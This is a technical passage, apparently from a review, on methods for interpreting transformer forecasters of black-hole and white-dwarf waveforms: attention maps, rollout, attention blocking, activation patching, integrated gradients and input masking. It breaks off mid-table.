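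They also measure how closely each map resembles its waveform. The calculation takes the mean height $m_i$ of each token and multiplies the means in pairs, which gives a table that is large where both tokens are high or both are low. It then subtracts the smallest product from every entry, sets the entries for later positions to zero, and normalises each row:

$$P_{ij}=\begin{cases}m_im_j-\min_{k,l}(m_km_l), & j\le i\\ 0, & j>i\end{cases}\qquad R_{ij}=\frac{P_{ij}}{\sum_k P_{ik}}.$$

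The correlation coefficient is the Pearson correlation between all the entries of $R$ and those of the attention map. The formula for $R$ assumes that normalising a row means dividing it by its sum, as softmax does. For the continuous signals, the average correlation exceeds 0.8, which Shi and colleagues take as a sign that the model accurately matches the wave's frequency and phase.

That figure is much weaker evidence of a match than it seems, because any two tables built like these will correlate. Both are zero above the diagonal and every row adds up to 1, so the entries are large in the short early rows and small in the long later ones. A uniform map, which spreads its weight evenly over all permitted positions so that every entry in row $i$ is $1/i$, contains no information about the wave. Yet for a plain cosine with a period of 12 tokens and a sequence of 1,050 tokens, its correlation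 with $R$ is about 0.9.

An average above 0.8 is therefore not evidence of phase matching if the calculation covers the full square table, as the published appendix describes. It would be better to drop the hidden positions and multiply each row by its number of permitted entries before computing the correlation. The uniform map would then have no variation left to correlate. Comparing each map with the wrong waveform would provide a second check.

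Averaging the points in each token causes a further problem in the white-dwarf model with short windows. Each token contains 32 points, 15 seconds apart, and so covers eight minutes. The fastest signals in the data repeat every 100 seconds, so averaging over eight minutes nearly erases them.

The visible grid is better evidence that the weights vary with phase than the coefficient is. It is still unclear whether the network had to learn anything about waves to produce the grid.

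### How wave height can shape a map

Suppose that an attention layer acts directly on the embedded samples. In the encoder-decoder models, the key of sample $j$ is then a linear function of its wave height $h_j$ and its position code, so the score for query $i$ splits into two parts:

$$\frac{q_i\cdot k_j}{\sqrt d}=a_i h_j+b_{ij},\qquad w_{ij}\propto \exp(a_ih_j+b_{ij}).$$

$a_i$ measures how strongly the query responds to wave height, and $b_{ij}$ depends on the position code of sample $j$ but not on its height. With $a_i=1$ and the same $b_{ij}$ for every sample, a crest at +1 gets $e^{1}/e^{-1}=e^2\approx7.4$ times the weight of a trough at −1. The map then shows stripes that follow the wave, although the layer has not learned to favor any particular time. If $a_i$ is negative, the troughs get the larger weights.

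Stretches with larger swings get more weight in total, whether $a_i$ is positive or negative, because the exponential function gains more at one extreme than it loses at the other. The average of $\exp(a_ih_j)$ over a cycle of amplitude $H$ is $I_0(a_iH)$, where $I_0$ is a modified Bessel function that grows with the size of its argument. To leading order, an inspiral's amplitude grows by a factor of about 2.7 between −5000M and −100M. If the amplitude reaches 1 at the end of the window, the late inspiral gets about 1.2 times the weight of the earliest part when $a_i=1$, and about 3.6 times when $a_i=3$.

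This would explain maps that follow the input's amplitude, as Tiki and colleagues describe. It would also explain a grid pattern. The query contains the wave height at its own position, so the score generally includes a term proportional to $h_ih_j$. If that term is positive, crests give more weight to crests and troughs to troughs, which produces a checkered pattern that tracks the phase. A layer with random matrices will generally have such a term too, but its sign is random.

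Wave height alone favours the late inspiral, so it cannot by itself explain Khan and colleagues' ringdown pattern. The preference for early times would have to come from the position codes or from the encoder's processing. If it came from the position codes, it would look much the same for every binary, which fits the consistency they report. It could still be a real part of how the network forecasts.

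The derivation only suggests an explanation for the published maps. Cross-attention acts on the encoder's output, and the CBS-GPT map comes from the last of 36 blocks, so earlier layers have already transformed the samples. As a control, an analyst could build the same model with several sets of random starting weights, leave it untrained, feed it the same waveforms and plot the same maps. Any stripes, grids or amplitude patterns in those maps would not be a result of training. None of the three groups reports this comparison.

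### Why a weight is not an attribution

Even an attention pattern that appears only after training wouldn't show how much each segment contributes to the forecast. One reason is that the encoder mixes information across time segments, so its output at −4500M may mostly contain information from −300M.

The size of the value vectors also matters. A position with weight 0.6 and a value vector of length 0.1 adds a vector of length 0.06 to the average, while one with weight 0.1 and a value vector of length 3 adds one of length 0.3. If all the value vectors were the same, the weights wouldn't matter, because a weighted average of identical vectors is always that vector. A head could then shift all its weight to the early inspiral without changing the forecast.

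An attention head may have very little effect on the forecast. *Less is More* (2025) measured how much each head changes the vectors it adds to in several trained forecasters. Every head in PatchTST, a transformer that reads a series in short patches, contributed at least 3% of the size of those vectors, but some heads in large general-purpose forecasters contributed less than 1%. Even a striking map from such a head explains almost nothing about the forecast. A published map for one head should therefore include the size of that head's output.

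Information also bypasses cross-attention. Residual connections add a layer's input to its output, and the decoder receives its own earlier predictions. Khan and colleagues' self-attention maps are mostly diagonal, with strong links between neighbouring steps, and diagonal entries often dominate Tiki and colleagues' maps too. The network may therefore predict the ringdown largely from its own prediction of the merger. If so, cross-attention during the ringdown would be weak evidence of which input segments determined the ringdown's frequency and decay.

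### The argument over attention as explanation

Tiki and colleagues support their warning by citing *Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019), which began a long dispute in language processing. Jain and Wallace proposed that if attention weights explain a prediction, they should agree with other measures of importance, and changing them should change the prediction. They tested this mainly on recurrent networks with one attention layer, using tasks such as text classification and question answering. The weights generally correlated only weakly with gradients and with the effect of leaving out each word. Shuffling the weights often changed the output very little, and Jain and Wallace could construct very different weights that gave nearly the same prediction.

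Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) objected in *Attention is not not Explanation* that this test separates the weights from the network that produced them. A network learns its attention together with its other parts, so weights constructed by hand for a single example don't show that any trained model would use them. A second possible explanation also doesn't prove the first one wrong. In their view, whether attention counts as an explanation depends on whether the user wants a plausible account or a faithful one, which matches what the model computes.

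They proposed their own tests. In one, they fixed the attention weights at uniform values and trained the rest of the network. This reduced accuracy only slightly on some of Jain and Wallace's datasets, so the learned weights could explain little about the predictions there. In another, they trained complete models to imitate the original predictions with different attention weights. They then used these weights to guide a simpler network that processed each word separately. The network did worse with them than with the original weights, which had therefore captured something useful about the words.

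The two papers disagree less about attention maps than their titles suggest. Neither justifies treating a map as a faithful attribution without further tests, and Wiegreffe and Pinter's uniform-weight test would suit waveform forecasters well. The model would be trained with every weight fixed at 1/2,450, so cross-attention would supply the same average vector to every predicted step. Three numbers determine Khan and colleagues' noise-free waveforms, so one vector could in principle hold enough information for the whole forecast. If this model forecast as well as the original, there would be little reason to interpret the original's pattern of weights.

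Abnar and Zuidema (2020) addressed the mixing problem in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*. Their method, attention rollout, traces weights back through the layers to the original inputs. It averages the heads of layer $l$ into one table $A_l$, mixes that table equally with the identity matrix $I$ to allow for the residual connection, and multiplies the results:

$$\tilde A_l=\tfrac12(A_l+I),\qquad R=\tilde A_L\cdots\tilde A_2\tilde A_1.$$

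On the language tasks studied, rollout agreed better than raw attention with importance scores from gradients and from blanking out words. To apply it to an encoder-decoder forecaster, we would multiply the cross-attention table by the rollout of the encoder. If all the cross-attention falls on the first 1000M of the window and the encoder has one layer with uniform self-attention, rollout assigns about 60% to that stretch and 40% to the rest of the inspiral.

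This correction is useful but crude. It assumes that attention and the residual connection contribute equally, and rollout still leaves out the value vectors and the feed-forward layers. Rollout also can't show how the forecast would change if the network lost access to a segment.

### Blocking attention to a segment

Blocking attention tests that directly. For chosen queries, the analyst adds minus infinity to the scores of every position in a segment $S$, just as a decoder's mask hides later positions. The remaining weights grow so that they still add up to 1. Let $W_{iS}$ be the total weight that query $i$ originally placed on the segment. Blocking then changes the head's output by

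$$\Delta_i=W_{iS}\,(\bar v_{\text{rest}}-\bar v_S),$$

where $\bar v_S$ and $\bar v_{\text{rest}}$ are the weighted averages of the value vectors inside and outside the segment. A large weight has no effect if the segment supplies the same content as the rest of the window. A small weight can have a large effect if the content is unusual. The formula covers only one head at one step. To find the effect on the forecast, the analyst has to run the rest of the network and compare the new forecast with the original.

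Where the analyst blocks attention determines what the test measures. Blocking cross-attention to positions from −5000M to −4000M stops the decoder from reading the encoder's output there, but other encoder positions may still hold information from those samples. To remove the samples completely, the analyst must also hide them from all other positions in the encoder's self-attention. In CBS-GPT, the analyst must hide the segment from every later token in all 36 blocks.

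The two encoder-decoder models should be easier to work with because each appears to have only one cross-attention layer, so a single intervention controls what the decoder can read. Khan and colleagues mention one encoder layer and one decoder layer. Tiki and colleagues' parameter count suggests the same, because one encoder block and one decoder block of the stated widths, with the usual bias and normalisation terms and a final convolution of width one, contain exactly the published 362,722 parameters. The separate layers for edge-on binaries would add to this total, so the published count may leave them out.

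Blocking attention avoids one weakness of zeroing the signal, since it doesn't introduce a long flat stretch that the network might treat as real data. But the network wasn't trained to forecast from windows with missing positions, and this may cause some of the increase in forecast error.

An analyst can also remove a whole attention head. *Language Models Grow Less Humanlike beyond Phase Transition* (2025) describes two ways to do this. One sets the head's output to zero and lets all later layers recompute their attention weights. The other records every attention weight in an intact run and reuses those weights after the head is removed, so only the content passing through later layers changes. The two methods gave similar results in the language models studied, but they could differ in a forecaster, because a changed prediction feeds back into every later step.

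### Swapping activations between waveforms

Activation patching replaces information with information from another waveform instead of removing it. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) describes the method's three runs for a robot-control model. The first two runs process a clean and a corrupted input and store the model's internal vectors, or activations. The third run repeats the corrupted input but substitutes the clean activation at one chosen place. The effect is the difference in some output measure between the third run and the second.

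For a waveform forecaster, the two inputs could be inspirals A and B with the same mass ratio and slightly different spins. The analyst runs A but replaces the encoder's outputs for segment $S$ with those from B. Write $\hat y_A$ and $\hat y_B$ for the two ordinary forecasts and $\hat y_S$ for the forecast after the swap. A natural measure is

$$r_S=\frac{\langle \hat y_S-\hat y_A,\;\hat y_B-\hat y_A\rangle}{\lVert \hat y_B-\hat y_A\rVert^2}.$$

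A value of 0 means the forecast hasn't moved towards B's, and a value of 1 means it has moved all the way. Repeating this with a different mass ratio and the same spins would show whether the decoder gets the two kinds of information from different places.

Detailed patching needs a separate run for each combination of segment and head. This takes a lot of computation for large models, but waveform forecasters are small. Tiki and colleagues' network takes 18 milliseconds per forecast on one graphics processor, so testing 49 segments in each of 10 heads would take about nine seconds per pair of waveforms.

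It is better to swap segments between waveforms at neighbouring points on the parameter grid. Waveforms with very different parameters are out of phase over much of the window, so a swapped segment won't fit its surroundings, and the forecast may fail for that reason alone. *A Mechanistic Lens on Semantic Conflicts* (2026), a study of language models reading code, warns that results can change with the pair of inputs, the size of the swapped part and the output measure, and that they are evidence of a causal contribution only under the chosen set-up.

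Swapping part of B into a run on A tests whether A's forecast depends on the part it replaces, while swapping that part of A into a run on B tests whether it is enough to bring back A's forecast. If many segments contain the same information about the spins, swapping any single one may have little effect in either direction.

### Interventions on other forecasting transformers

None of the three gravitational-wave papers blocks attention or swaps activations. Researchers have done related experiments on general forecasters, but they mostly intervened on whole components rather than time segments.

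The most detailed evidence comes from *Tokenization and Architecture Jointly Allocate Component Roles in Time Series Transformers* (Kim and Kim, 2026), which used eight standard datasets, including weather, traffic and electricity use. Removing self-attention from trained PatchTST models raised the average squared error by 14.4%, but models trained without attention from the start had an error only 2.0% higher than the full models. The trained models relied on attention, but a model trained without it could do nearly as well. Kim and Kim add that part of the 14.4% may arise because the later layers had never received inputs without attention's contribution. Blocking a segment could raise the error for the same reason.

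Kim and Kim also tried activation patching. They shuffled the input in chunks of 16 steps, then restored the first layer's clean attention output. This lowered the squared error by 0.036 to 0.229 on four datasets and by at most 0.022 on the other four. Restoring the feed-forward output recovered more on seven of the eight, but they don't treat that as a fair comparison, because the network had computed the clean feed-forward output from clean attention. An analyst who swaps activations late in a waveform forecaster will face the same bias.

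Other studies also found attention easy to replace. In *Why Attention Fails* (2025), PatchTST's squared error on a dataset of electrical transformer temperatures fell from 0.404 to 0.384 when attention was set to zero, and to 0.381 when each position attended only to itself. *SPAT* (2025) removed redundant attention modules from trained forecasters and kept or improved their accuracy, although tests on unfamiliar datasets showed that some modules mattered.

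These results don't carry over directly to black-hole forecasters. PatchTST's final linear layer reads all the patches together, so it can combine information from different times without attention. In the models of Khan and colleagues and Tiki and colleagues, the feed-forward layers process each position separately, and information from the input window can reach the forecast only through cross-attention, except for the last sample, which also starts off the decoder. Removing all cross-attention would therefore ruin the forecast without showing which segments matter. Kim and Kim make the same point about CATS, a forecaster in which cross-attention is the only path from the input. Blocking one segment at a time is more useful.

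### Context parroting

A forecaster that copies from earlier in its input should leave a recognisable attention pattern. In *Context parroting*, Zhang and Gilpin give an algorithm that finds the stretch with the smallest Euclidean distance to the last $D$ points of the window, then copies what followed it. If the copied part is shorter than the forecast, the algorithm repeats it. The search excludes the most recent stretches so that it doesn't match the end of the window with itself.

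Zhang and Gilpin give an example in which Chronos, a general-purpose forecaster, receives 512 points from one variable of the chaotic Lorenz system. Its forecast closely follows what came after an earlier, similar stretch. Chronos also does more than copy, since it beats the parroting algorithm when the window is short. They suggest that it may then continue the local trend.

Zhang and Gilpin compare parroting to induction heads, which complete repeated patterns in text. After a sequence such as A, B, …, A, an induction head makes the model more likely to predict B. In the small two-layer model described in *Understanding AI from the Inside (2026)*, a head in the first layer adds information about each token to the position that follows it. The induction head in the second layer can then find the position after the earlier A and copy its content. Removing induction heads from small attention-only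 models impairs their ability to learn from context, which is causal evidence that the heads contribute to it. For Chronos, Zhang and Gilpin argue from the similarity between the two operations and don't test individual heads.

An analyst could test a forecaster for parroting by changing the points just after the best-matching stretch while leaving the stretch intact. A network that copies should reproduce the change in its forecast. Blocking attention to those points should make such a network switch to the next-best match or lose accuracy.

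The same experiment could show what the grids in CBS-GPT's attention maps mean. If the network copied from earlier cycles of a steady white-dwarf signal, we would expect its attention weights to follow the phase. But the network could also produce a grid while extrapolating from the last few samples. If the forecast stays accurate when the network can read only the last few tokens, the network doesn't need to copy from distant cycles.

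### Testing the ringdown claim

Khan and colleagues' claim about the early inspiral would also be fairly easy to test. An analyst could block cross-attention to the stretch from −5000M to −3000M for only the roughly 65 predicted steps after the merger, and supply the earlier predictions from an unchanged run. As a control, they would block an equally long stretch from −2100M to −100M. If blocking the early stretch barely changes the ringdown, the map's focus there isn't a sign that the ringdown depends directly on those positions.

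If the ringdown does change, the next step is to trace where the content at those positions came from. Blocking the early positions from attending to the late inspiral inside the encoder would show whether they hold information about later samples. If they do, cross-attention could be concentrated on the early inspiral even though the forecast depends on the late inspiral, where Tiki and colleagues found their own model most sensitive in a masking experiment.

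## Computing gradients and integrated gradients

Blocking attention takes a new run for every segment. A gradient gives the forecast's response to every input sample at once, and the analyst can group the samples into segments afterwards. The gradient map is a table of derivatives with one entry for each input sample $x_j$ and each horizon $h$:

$$G_{j,h}=\frac{d\hat x_{t+h}}{dx_j}.$$

An entry of 1.7 means raising $x_j$ by a tiny amount ε raises the prediction at horizon $h$ by about 1.7ε. For toy forecaster A, which predicts $\sqrt3\,x(t)-x(t-1)$, the map is the table of total weights given earlier, and it is the same for every input. A trained network's map changes from one waveform to the next because the network is not a fixed weighted sum.

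The software that trains a network can also compute this map. One backward pass gives the derivatives of one output with respect to all inputs. Khan and colleagues' model predicts 115 steps, so it would need 115 backward passes per waveform, regardless of the number of input samples.

### Differentiating through the rollout

To compute gradients for a free-running forecast, the analyst must append each prediction to the input sequence without detaching it from the computation graph, run the model to the last horizon, and then take a backward pass from each predicted sample. The derivatives then include both the inputs' direct influence and their influence through earlier predictions.

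A teacher-forced pass lets a transformer compute all horizons in parallel, but it treats the earlier values as constants, so the gradient captures only the input's direct effect and omits its effect through earlier predictions. The pass also evaluates the derivatives at the true continuation, where those of a nonlinear network may differ from those along the actual forecast. Feeding back the saved free-running predictions as constants fixes only this second problem.

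Two coding mistakes give wrong maps without an error message. Many generation routines detach each prediction from the computation before reusing it, which removes the influence carried through earlier predictions. In Tiki and colleagues' set-up, the encoder's and decoder's copies of the last input sample must come from the same variable, or the map will omit one of that sample's routes to the forecast. A quick test for either mistake is to raise one input sample by 0.01, rerun the forecast, and compare the change with the map. For A, raising $x(t)$ by 0.01 changes the prediction at horizon 3 by 0.017, while a detached computation would give a derivative of zero.

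### Growth with horizon

Suppose that a forecaster updates a state $s_k$, the set of recent values that its rule needs. The chain rule turns the derivative over $h$ steps into a product of one-step derivatives:

$$\frac{ds_h}{ds_0}=J_{h-1}\cdots J_1J_0,\qquad J_k=\frac{\partial s_{k+1}}{\partial s_k}.$$

In a chaotic system this product typically grows like $e^{\lambda h}$, where the Lyapunov exponent λ measures how fast nearby states separate. For example, the values of $x_{k+1}=4x_k(1-x_k)$ stay between 0 and 1, but its derivatives roughly double at each step and reach about a million after 20 steps. Such a derivative is correct, but it only describes the effect of changes smaller than about one part in a million, so it is a poor guide to what would happen if a whole segment were missing.

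A's gradients do not exceed 2 at any horizon. Gradients for noise-free inspirals should also be fairly well behaved, because three numbers determine the waveform and it varies smoothly with them. For a chaotic signal, it would be sensible to print the overall size of each column of the map before rescaling it, and to combine windows using medians, because a few windows with steep gradients can dominate a mean. The map stops being useful at the horizon where input perturbations of a realistic size no longer produce the changes it predicts.

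### Integrated gradients

Gradients can also understate an input's effect. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example of a function that rises from 0 to 1 as its input goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat. At an input of 2 the gradient is zero, even though raising the input from 0 to 2 changed the output from 0 to 1. Gradients with respect to attention scores can similarly be near zero when one position already has nearly all the weight.

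Their solution, integrated gradients, averages the gradient along a straight line from a reference $x'$ to the real input $x$:

$$IG_j=(x_j-x'_j)\int_0^1\frac{\partial F\big(x'+\alpha(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_j}\,d\alpha,\qquad \sum_j IG_j=F(x)-F(x').$$

Here $F$ is the number to explain, such as the prediction at one horizon. The second equation, called completeness, follows from the fundamental theorem of calculus: adding up the small changes along the line gives the whole change. In practice there are five steps:

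1. Choose a reference window and record its forecast.
2. Make a series of windows between the reference and the real input, at $\alpha=1/m, 2/m,\dots,1$.
3. Compute the gradient of $F$ for each window and average the results.
4. Multiply each average by the difference $x_j-x'_j$.
5. Check that the attributions add up to $F(x)-F(x')$, and increase $m$ if they don't.

Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually bring the sum within 5%, but they used 100 to 1,000 for a translation model because it was highly nonlinear. They attributed each of that model's output words separately to the input words, much as a lag-by-horizon map attributes each predicted sample to the input samples. With 100 points, a full map for Khan and colleagues' model would take 11,500 backward passes per waveform.

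A 5% tolerance makes little sense when the predicted wave is near zero, so an analyst should compare the error with the wave's amplitude instead. Chaos can also make the integral impractical to compute. As the input to the chaotic rule above goes from 0 to 1, its 20-step forecast crosses the whole range about a million times, which is too many for 300 points to capture.

Passing the sum check doesn't validate the reference or the path, because any smooth path between the same endpoints gives the same sum. Sundararajan and colleagues justify the straight line by symmetry, since it is the only single path that always gives equal credit to two inputs with interchangeable roles and equal values. But they concede that averaging over several paths can meet the same requirements and give different answers. For example, if a model outputs the smaller of its two inputs, the inputs are 1 and 3, and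 the reference is zero, the straight line gives all the credit to the first input, while averaging over the two orders of restoring the inputs gives each input half. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that each uniqueness result fixes the class of methods and the path in advance.

For some forecasters, averaging the gradients along the path makes no difference. If a model divides each window by its standard deviation and multiplies the forecast by it at the end, then $F(\alpha x)=\alpha F(x)$. Its gradient is therefore the same all along the line from zero to the input, so integrated gradients equal the input multiplied by the gradient at that input.

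### Models that agree on every real signal

*The Failures of Marginal Influence-Based Attribution Methods for Global Time Series Explanations* (2026) describes a problem that affects both plain and integrated gradients. Suppose that the second input always equals δ times the first. The models

$$f_1=\beta x_2,\qquad f_3=\beta x_2+\gamma(x_2-\delta x_1)$$

then agree on all real data, because the extra bracket is zero. But $f_3$ has a gradient of −γδ with respect to $x_1$, and in the experiments all four gradient methods gave $x_1$ credit under $f_3$ and none under $f_1$. The paper counts this as a failure because it requires models that agree on real data to have the same attributions.

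That requirement would keep a waveform analyst from discovering that forecasters A and B, which also agree on every real signal, use different samples. For this purpose, the nonzero gradient in $f_3$ is correct. But a gradient at one sample can reflect a response that training on smooth waveforms never constrained, so drawing physical conclusions from it still requires caution.

Integrated gradients also work well for forecaster D. On the line from zero to a real cosine, every window except the silent starting point is a cosine with a smaller amplitude, so D never switches to copying and gets the same attributions as A.

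### Zero crossings

A is a weighted sum, so with a zero reference its integrated gradients are just weight times value:

| Moment | x(t−1) | x(t) | Prediction | Credit to x(t−1) | Credit to x(t) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crest comes next | 0.5 | 0.866 | 1 | −0.5 | 1.5 |
| Quarter cycle later | 0.866 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.866 | 0.866 |
| One more step | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0 |

In the last row, $x(t)$ has the largest weight in the rule, 1.73, but gets no credit because the wave is crossing zero there, so the real value and the reference are the same. A's dependence on that sample hasn't changed.

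A zero reference therefore leaves blank stripes on the map at every zero crossing in the window. A reader could easily mistake these for a sign that the network relies only on crests and troughs. This is a serious limitation for waves, because the timing of the crossings shows how fast the wave is oscillating. Kechris, Dan and Atienza (2025), in *Time series saliency maps*, found a similar pattern with a small network built to tell slow cosines from fast ones. Integrated gradients highlighted points at regular intervals but did not make it clear that the network was filtering by frequency.

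One remedy is to average absolute attributions over many waves that differ only in phase. For A, this restores the correct ratio of 1.73 to 1 between the two samples. Plotting the gradient map alongside also helps, because a zero crossing doesn't affect A's gradient.

### Other references

Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a reference input that contains no signal and gives an output near zero. An all-zero window may not give a near-zero output in a transformer, because the network still receives the position codes. If every training waveform merges at the same time, the network could forecast a typical merger even from zeros. The attributions would then explain only how the real forecast differs from that typical merger. Plotting the forecast for an all-zero window before using it as the reference would show whether this happens.

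With a copy of the wave shifted by a quarter cycle as the baseline, the zero crossing gets a nonzero attribution. In the last row of the table, the copy a quarter cycle ahead has values of −0.866 and −1, and A predicts −0.866 for it. The attributions become −1.37 for $x(t-1)$ and 1.73 for $x(t)$. Before rounding, they add up to 0.37, the difference between the two predictions. But the attribution is now zero at the points where the two waves cross, an eighth of a cycle away. For an inspiral, the copy should come from the same binary with a different orbital phase, because a fixed shift in time is a different fraction of a cycle early and late in the window.

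Expected Gradients, which *What Places an Action Boundary?* (2026) lists among the established variants, averages attributions over references drawn from the data. *Integrated Gradient Correlation* (2024) shows that the averaged attributions add up to the prediction minus the mean prediction for the references. Averaging the signed attributions does not improve them for A, however. Each reference gives sample $j$ the attribution $\beta_j(x_j-r_j)$, and if the references cover all phases evenly, $r_j$ averages to zero. The result is $\beta_j x_j$, the same as with a zero reference, so the attribution is still zero wherever $x_j=0$, however large $\beta_j$ is.

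Averaging the absolute attributions avoids this. With reference waves of amplitude 1 at all phases, a sample at a zero crossing gets an attribution of about 0.64 times the size of its weight, and a sample at a crest gets an attribution equal to that size. But the attributions no longer add up to a change in prediction.

To explain why two forecasts differ, we can use the input waveform of one as the reference for the other. Mei and Lin (2026) describe this approach for bank loss forecasts in *Attributing Differences Between Forecast Runs to Input Changes*, with last year's inputs as the reference and this year's as the input. They warn that the mixtures of the two inputs must be meaningful. For waves, this depends on phase, because the average of two equal waves half a cycle apart is zero. Waveforms from two binaries with nearly the same masses and spins are safer, as they were for swapping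 activations.

In *Shift-Invariant Feature Attribution in the Application of Wireless Electrocardiograms*, Getnet, Tasissa and Dargie (2026) address the phase problem for a network that recognises physical activity from heart signals. They use a resting heartbeat as the baseline instead of zeros, because no living heart produces a flat signal. They shift this baseline within one cycle to match the input's phase, since a mismatch creates spurious attributions. Their formula picks the shift with the largest absolute inner product, which could select an upside-down copy when the wave is nearly sinusoidal. For waveform analysis, dropping the absolute value would avoid this.

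Alignment also changes what the attributions measure for a forecaster. Where the heartbeat starts doesn't matter for classifying whether someone is running, but a forecaster needs the phase to predict the next sample. Using an aligned reference removes much of the credit for phase, so the attributions mainly reflect differences in frequency, amplitude and shape. A physicist may want this, but the map will understate how much the network relies on phase.

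There is little reason to expect one best reference. *GRAIL* (Menadjiev, Shen and colleagues, 2026), which presents a method for assigning credit to named parts of a heartbeat, reports that the choice of reference often dominates the explanation. If two sensible references pick out different parts of an inspiral, the write-up should include both maps and explain what each one compares.

### Adding samples into segments

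Suppose one segment contains A's last two samples. When the prediction is 0, their credits of 0.866 and −0.866 cancel, so the segment gets no credit even though it determines the entire forecast. Zero credit is correct in the sense that setting both samples to zero would leave the prediction at 0, but it is misleading as a measure of whether the network uses the segment.

Removing several points together can have little effect on a prediction if their individual effects cancel. In *TIMING*, Jang, Kim and Yang (2025) removed the top 10% of points from intensive-care records used to predict death in hospital. When they ranked points by the absolute size of their integrated gradients, 97.4% of the predicted classes stayed the same, compared with 85.5% when they kept the signs, so that the selected points all pushed the prediction in the same direction.

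The right sum depends on the question:

- Keep the signs to find a segment's net effect on one definite quantity, such as the height of the predicted peak. This also preserves the sum property.
- Add absolute values to find where the network responds to the input at all. If the segments differ in length, use an average per sample.
- To describe a segment's typical effect, add with signs inside it for each waveform, then take the root mean square over waveforms with different phases.

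For A, the third option gives the two-sample segment a score of 0.71 and every other segment zero. This score doesn't depend on the phase of a single waveform, but contributions still cancel if they do so in every waveform. Summing absolute values would miss this cancellation. For example, a network might put weights of 5 and −5 on neighbouring samples of a very smooth wave, and the absolute total would be large even though the net effect is almost zero.

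### TIMING and other versions for time series

With a zero reference, every point on the path is a quieter copy of the whole input. Jang and colleagues object that this never tests what happens when the relationships between different times break down, and that the quiet copies may be unlike anything in the training data. Their method, TIMING (temporality-aware integrated gradients), therefore leaves some segments at full strength while scaling down the rest. Let $M_j=1$ for samples that it scales down and 0 for those it keeps. Then

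$$T_j=\mathbb{E}_M\!\left[x_j\int_0^1\frac{\partial F\big(\alpha\,M\odot x+(1-M)\odot x\big)}{\partial x_j}\,d\alpha\;\middle|\;M_j=1\right],$$

where ⊙ multiplies sample by sample. The expectation averages over random choices of segments. To save time, the method draws a new set of segments at each point on the path instead of computing a full integral for each set. By default it keeps 50 segments of 10 to 48 steps each.

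Jang and colleagues tested TIMING on eight classification datasets, two synthetic and six real, mainly with a small recurrent network. They scored attributions by removing points one at a time, in order of absolute attribution, and adding up the resulting changes in the predicted probabilities. When zeros replaced the removed points, TIMING beat ordinary integrated gradients on all six real datasets. The improvement was 109.8% for simulated boiler faults and 34.8% for semiconductor wafer faults, but only 8.7% for intensive-care data and 1.0% for freezer recordings.

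The evidence for using whole segments is weaker. In a separate comparison on the intensive-care data, integrated gradients scored 0.342, a version that kept random single points scored up to 0.354, and TIMING scored 0.366, each with a standard error of about 0.02. On a synthetic dataset whose labels depended on known points, TIMING recovered far fewer of those points than the best rival method. Jang and colleagues reply that a classifier need not use the points that generated the label. That is a fair objection to the test, but it means the case for TIMING depends largely on a score they designed.

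For waveform forecasters, TIMING has further drawbacks. Its attributions lack the sum property, and the factor $x_j$ in its formula still makes them zero wherever the waveform crosses zero. A's gradient is constant, so TIMING gives it the same attributions as integrated gradients from zero. TIMING also keeps some segments at high amplitude and others at low amplitude, which creates sudden jumps that no inspiral contains.

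Kechris and colleagues change the units instead. They convert the signal into components such as frequencies, or a trend and a seasonal cycle, and compute integrated gradients for those components. If $z=T(x)$ is a reversible transformation with real values, the attribution is

$$IG_i=(z_i-z'_i)\int_0^1\frac{\partial F\big(T^{-1}(z'+\alpha(z-z'))\big)}{\partial z_i}\,d\alpha.$$

They extend this to complex values to cover the Fourier transform too. In the cosine example, the frequency map has a single component at the wave's frequency, which matches how they built the network.

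They also apply the method to Google's TimesFM forecaster, using a series with an exponential trend and a seasonal cycle. For the next step, the method attributes 7.5 units of the forecast to the trend and −1.96 to the seasonal cycle. Further ahead, the forecast's absolute error grows from 0.2 to 2.14. The trend's contribution is then off by 21% and the seasonal contribution is off by 5.1%, so in this single example most of the error comes from underestimating the trend.

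Attributions to frequencies over the whole window don't show which parts of the window a network relies on. A short-time Fourier transform, which Kechris and colleagues also support, would give attributions by both time and frequency, and individual zero crossings would no longer leave gaps. Cancellation would remain, however. On A, with a plain Fourier transform, the only frequency present gets an attribution equal to the prediction, so its attribution is zero when the prediction is zero.

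The choice of integration path can affect which part of an inspiral gets credit. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) uses a path that restores low frequencies before high ones, to avoid the noisy gradients that fine detail can cause in image models. An inspiral's frequency rises with time, so this path would restore roughly the early part before the late part. If both parts contain the same information, the early part could get more of the credit because it is restored while the late part is still mostly missing.

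### Keeping the time axis

*RainPro-8* (2025), which forecasts rain up to eight hours ahead, includes a plot much closer to a lag-by-horizon map. It shows integrated gradients for the radar and satellite input times against forecast lead time. The reference sets each input to its minimum value, because the model then predicts almost no chance of rain. This meets the requirement of a near-zero output without assuming that an input of zero means "no signal".

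By contrast, *HMM-LSTM Fusion Model for Economic Forecasting* (2025) averages its attributions over the test set and all input lags. This ranks the economic variables but discards information about which lags mattered. For a black-hole waveform forecaster with one input signal, the same averaging would reduce the attributions to a single number.

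## Masking segments of the input

To mask a segment of the input window, the analyst replaces the whole segment, runs the forecaster again, and measures how much the forecast changes. This works with any forecaster the analyst can run. Because masking makes a large change to the input, it can reveal effects that are missed by a gradient, which describes only the response to a very small change. One such effect is a response that has already levelled off.

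The procedure has five steps:

1. Divide the input window into segments and choose a fill to replace them with.
2. Run the forecaster freely on the intact window and save the forecast.
3. Replace one segment, run the whole forecast again, and save the result.
4. Record the loss of accuracy, the change in the forecast, or both.
5. Repeat for every segment and for many waveforms with different phases, masses and spins.

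If $\hat y$ is the intact forecast, $\hat y^{(S)}$ is the forecast with segment $S$ masked and $y$ is the true continuation, the two measurements are

$$L_S=\mathcal O(y,\hat y)-\mathcal O(y,\hat y^{(S)}),\qquad c_{S,h}=\hat y_h-\hat y^{(S)}_h.$$

The loss $L_S$ is one number per segment. The change $c_{S,h}$ has a value at every horizon, so each masked run fills a whole row of the lag-by-horizon map. Tiki and colleagues' network would process 49 segments in under a second per waveform. Overlap ignores some errors of timing and amplitude, so it helps to also record the time and height of the predicted peak.

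### Zeros on the toy forecasters

Suppose that the next sample of the cosine is a crest, so the correct forecast is 1. The samples that matter are then $x(t-1)=0.5$, $x(t)=0.87$ and $x(t-11)=1$. Setting some of them to zero gives these forecasts:

| Samples set to zero | A | B | C | D |
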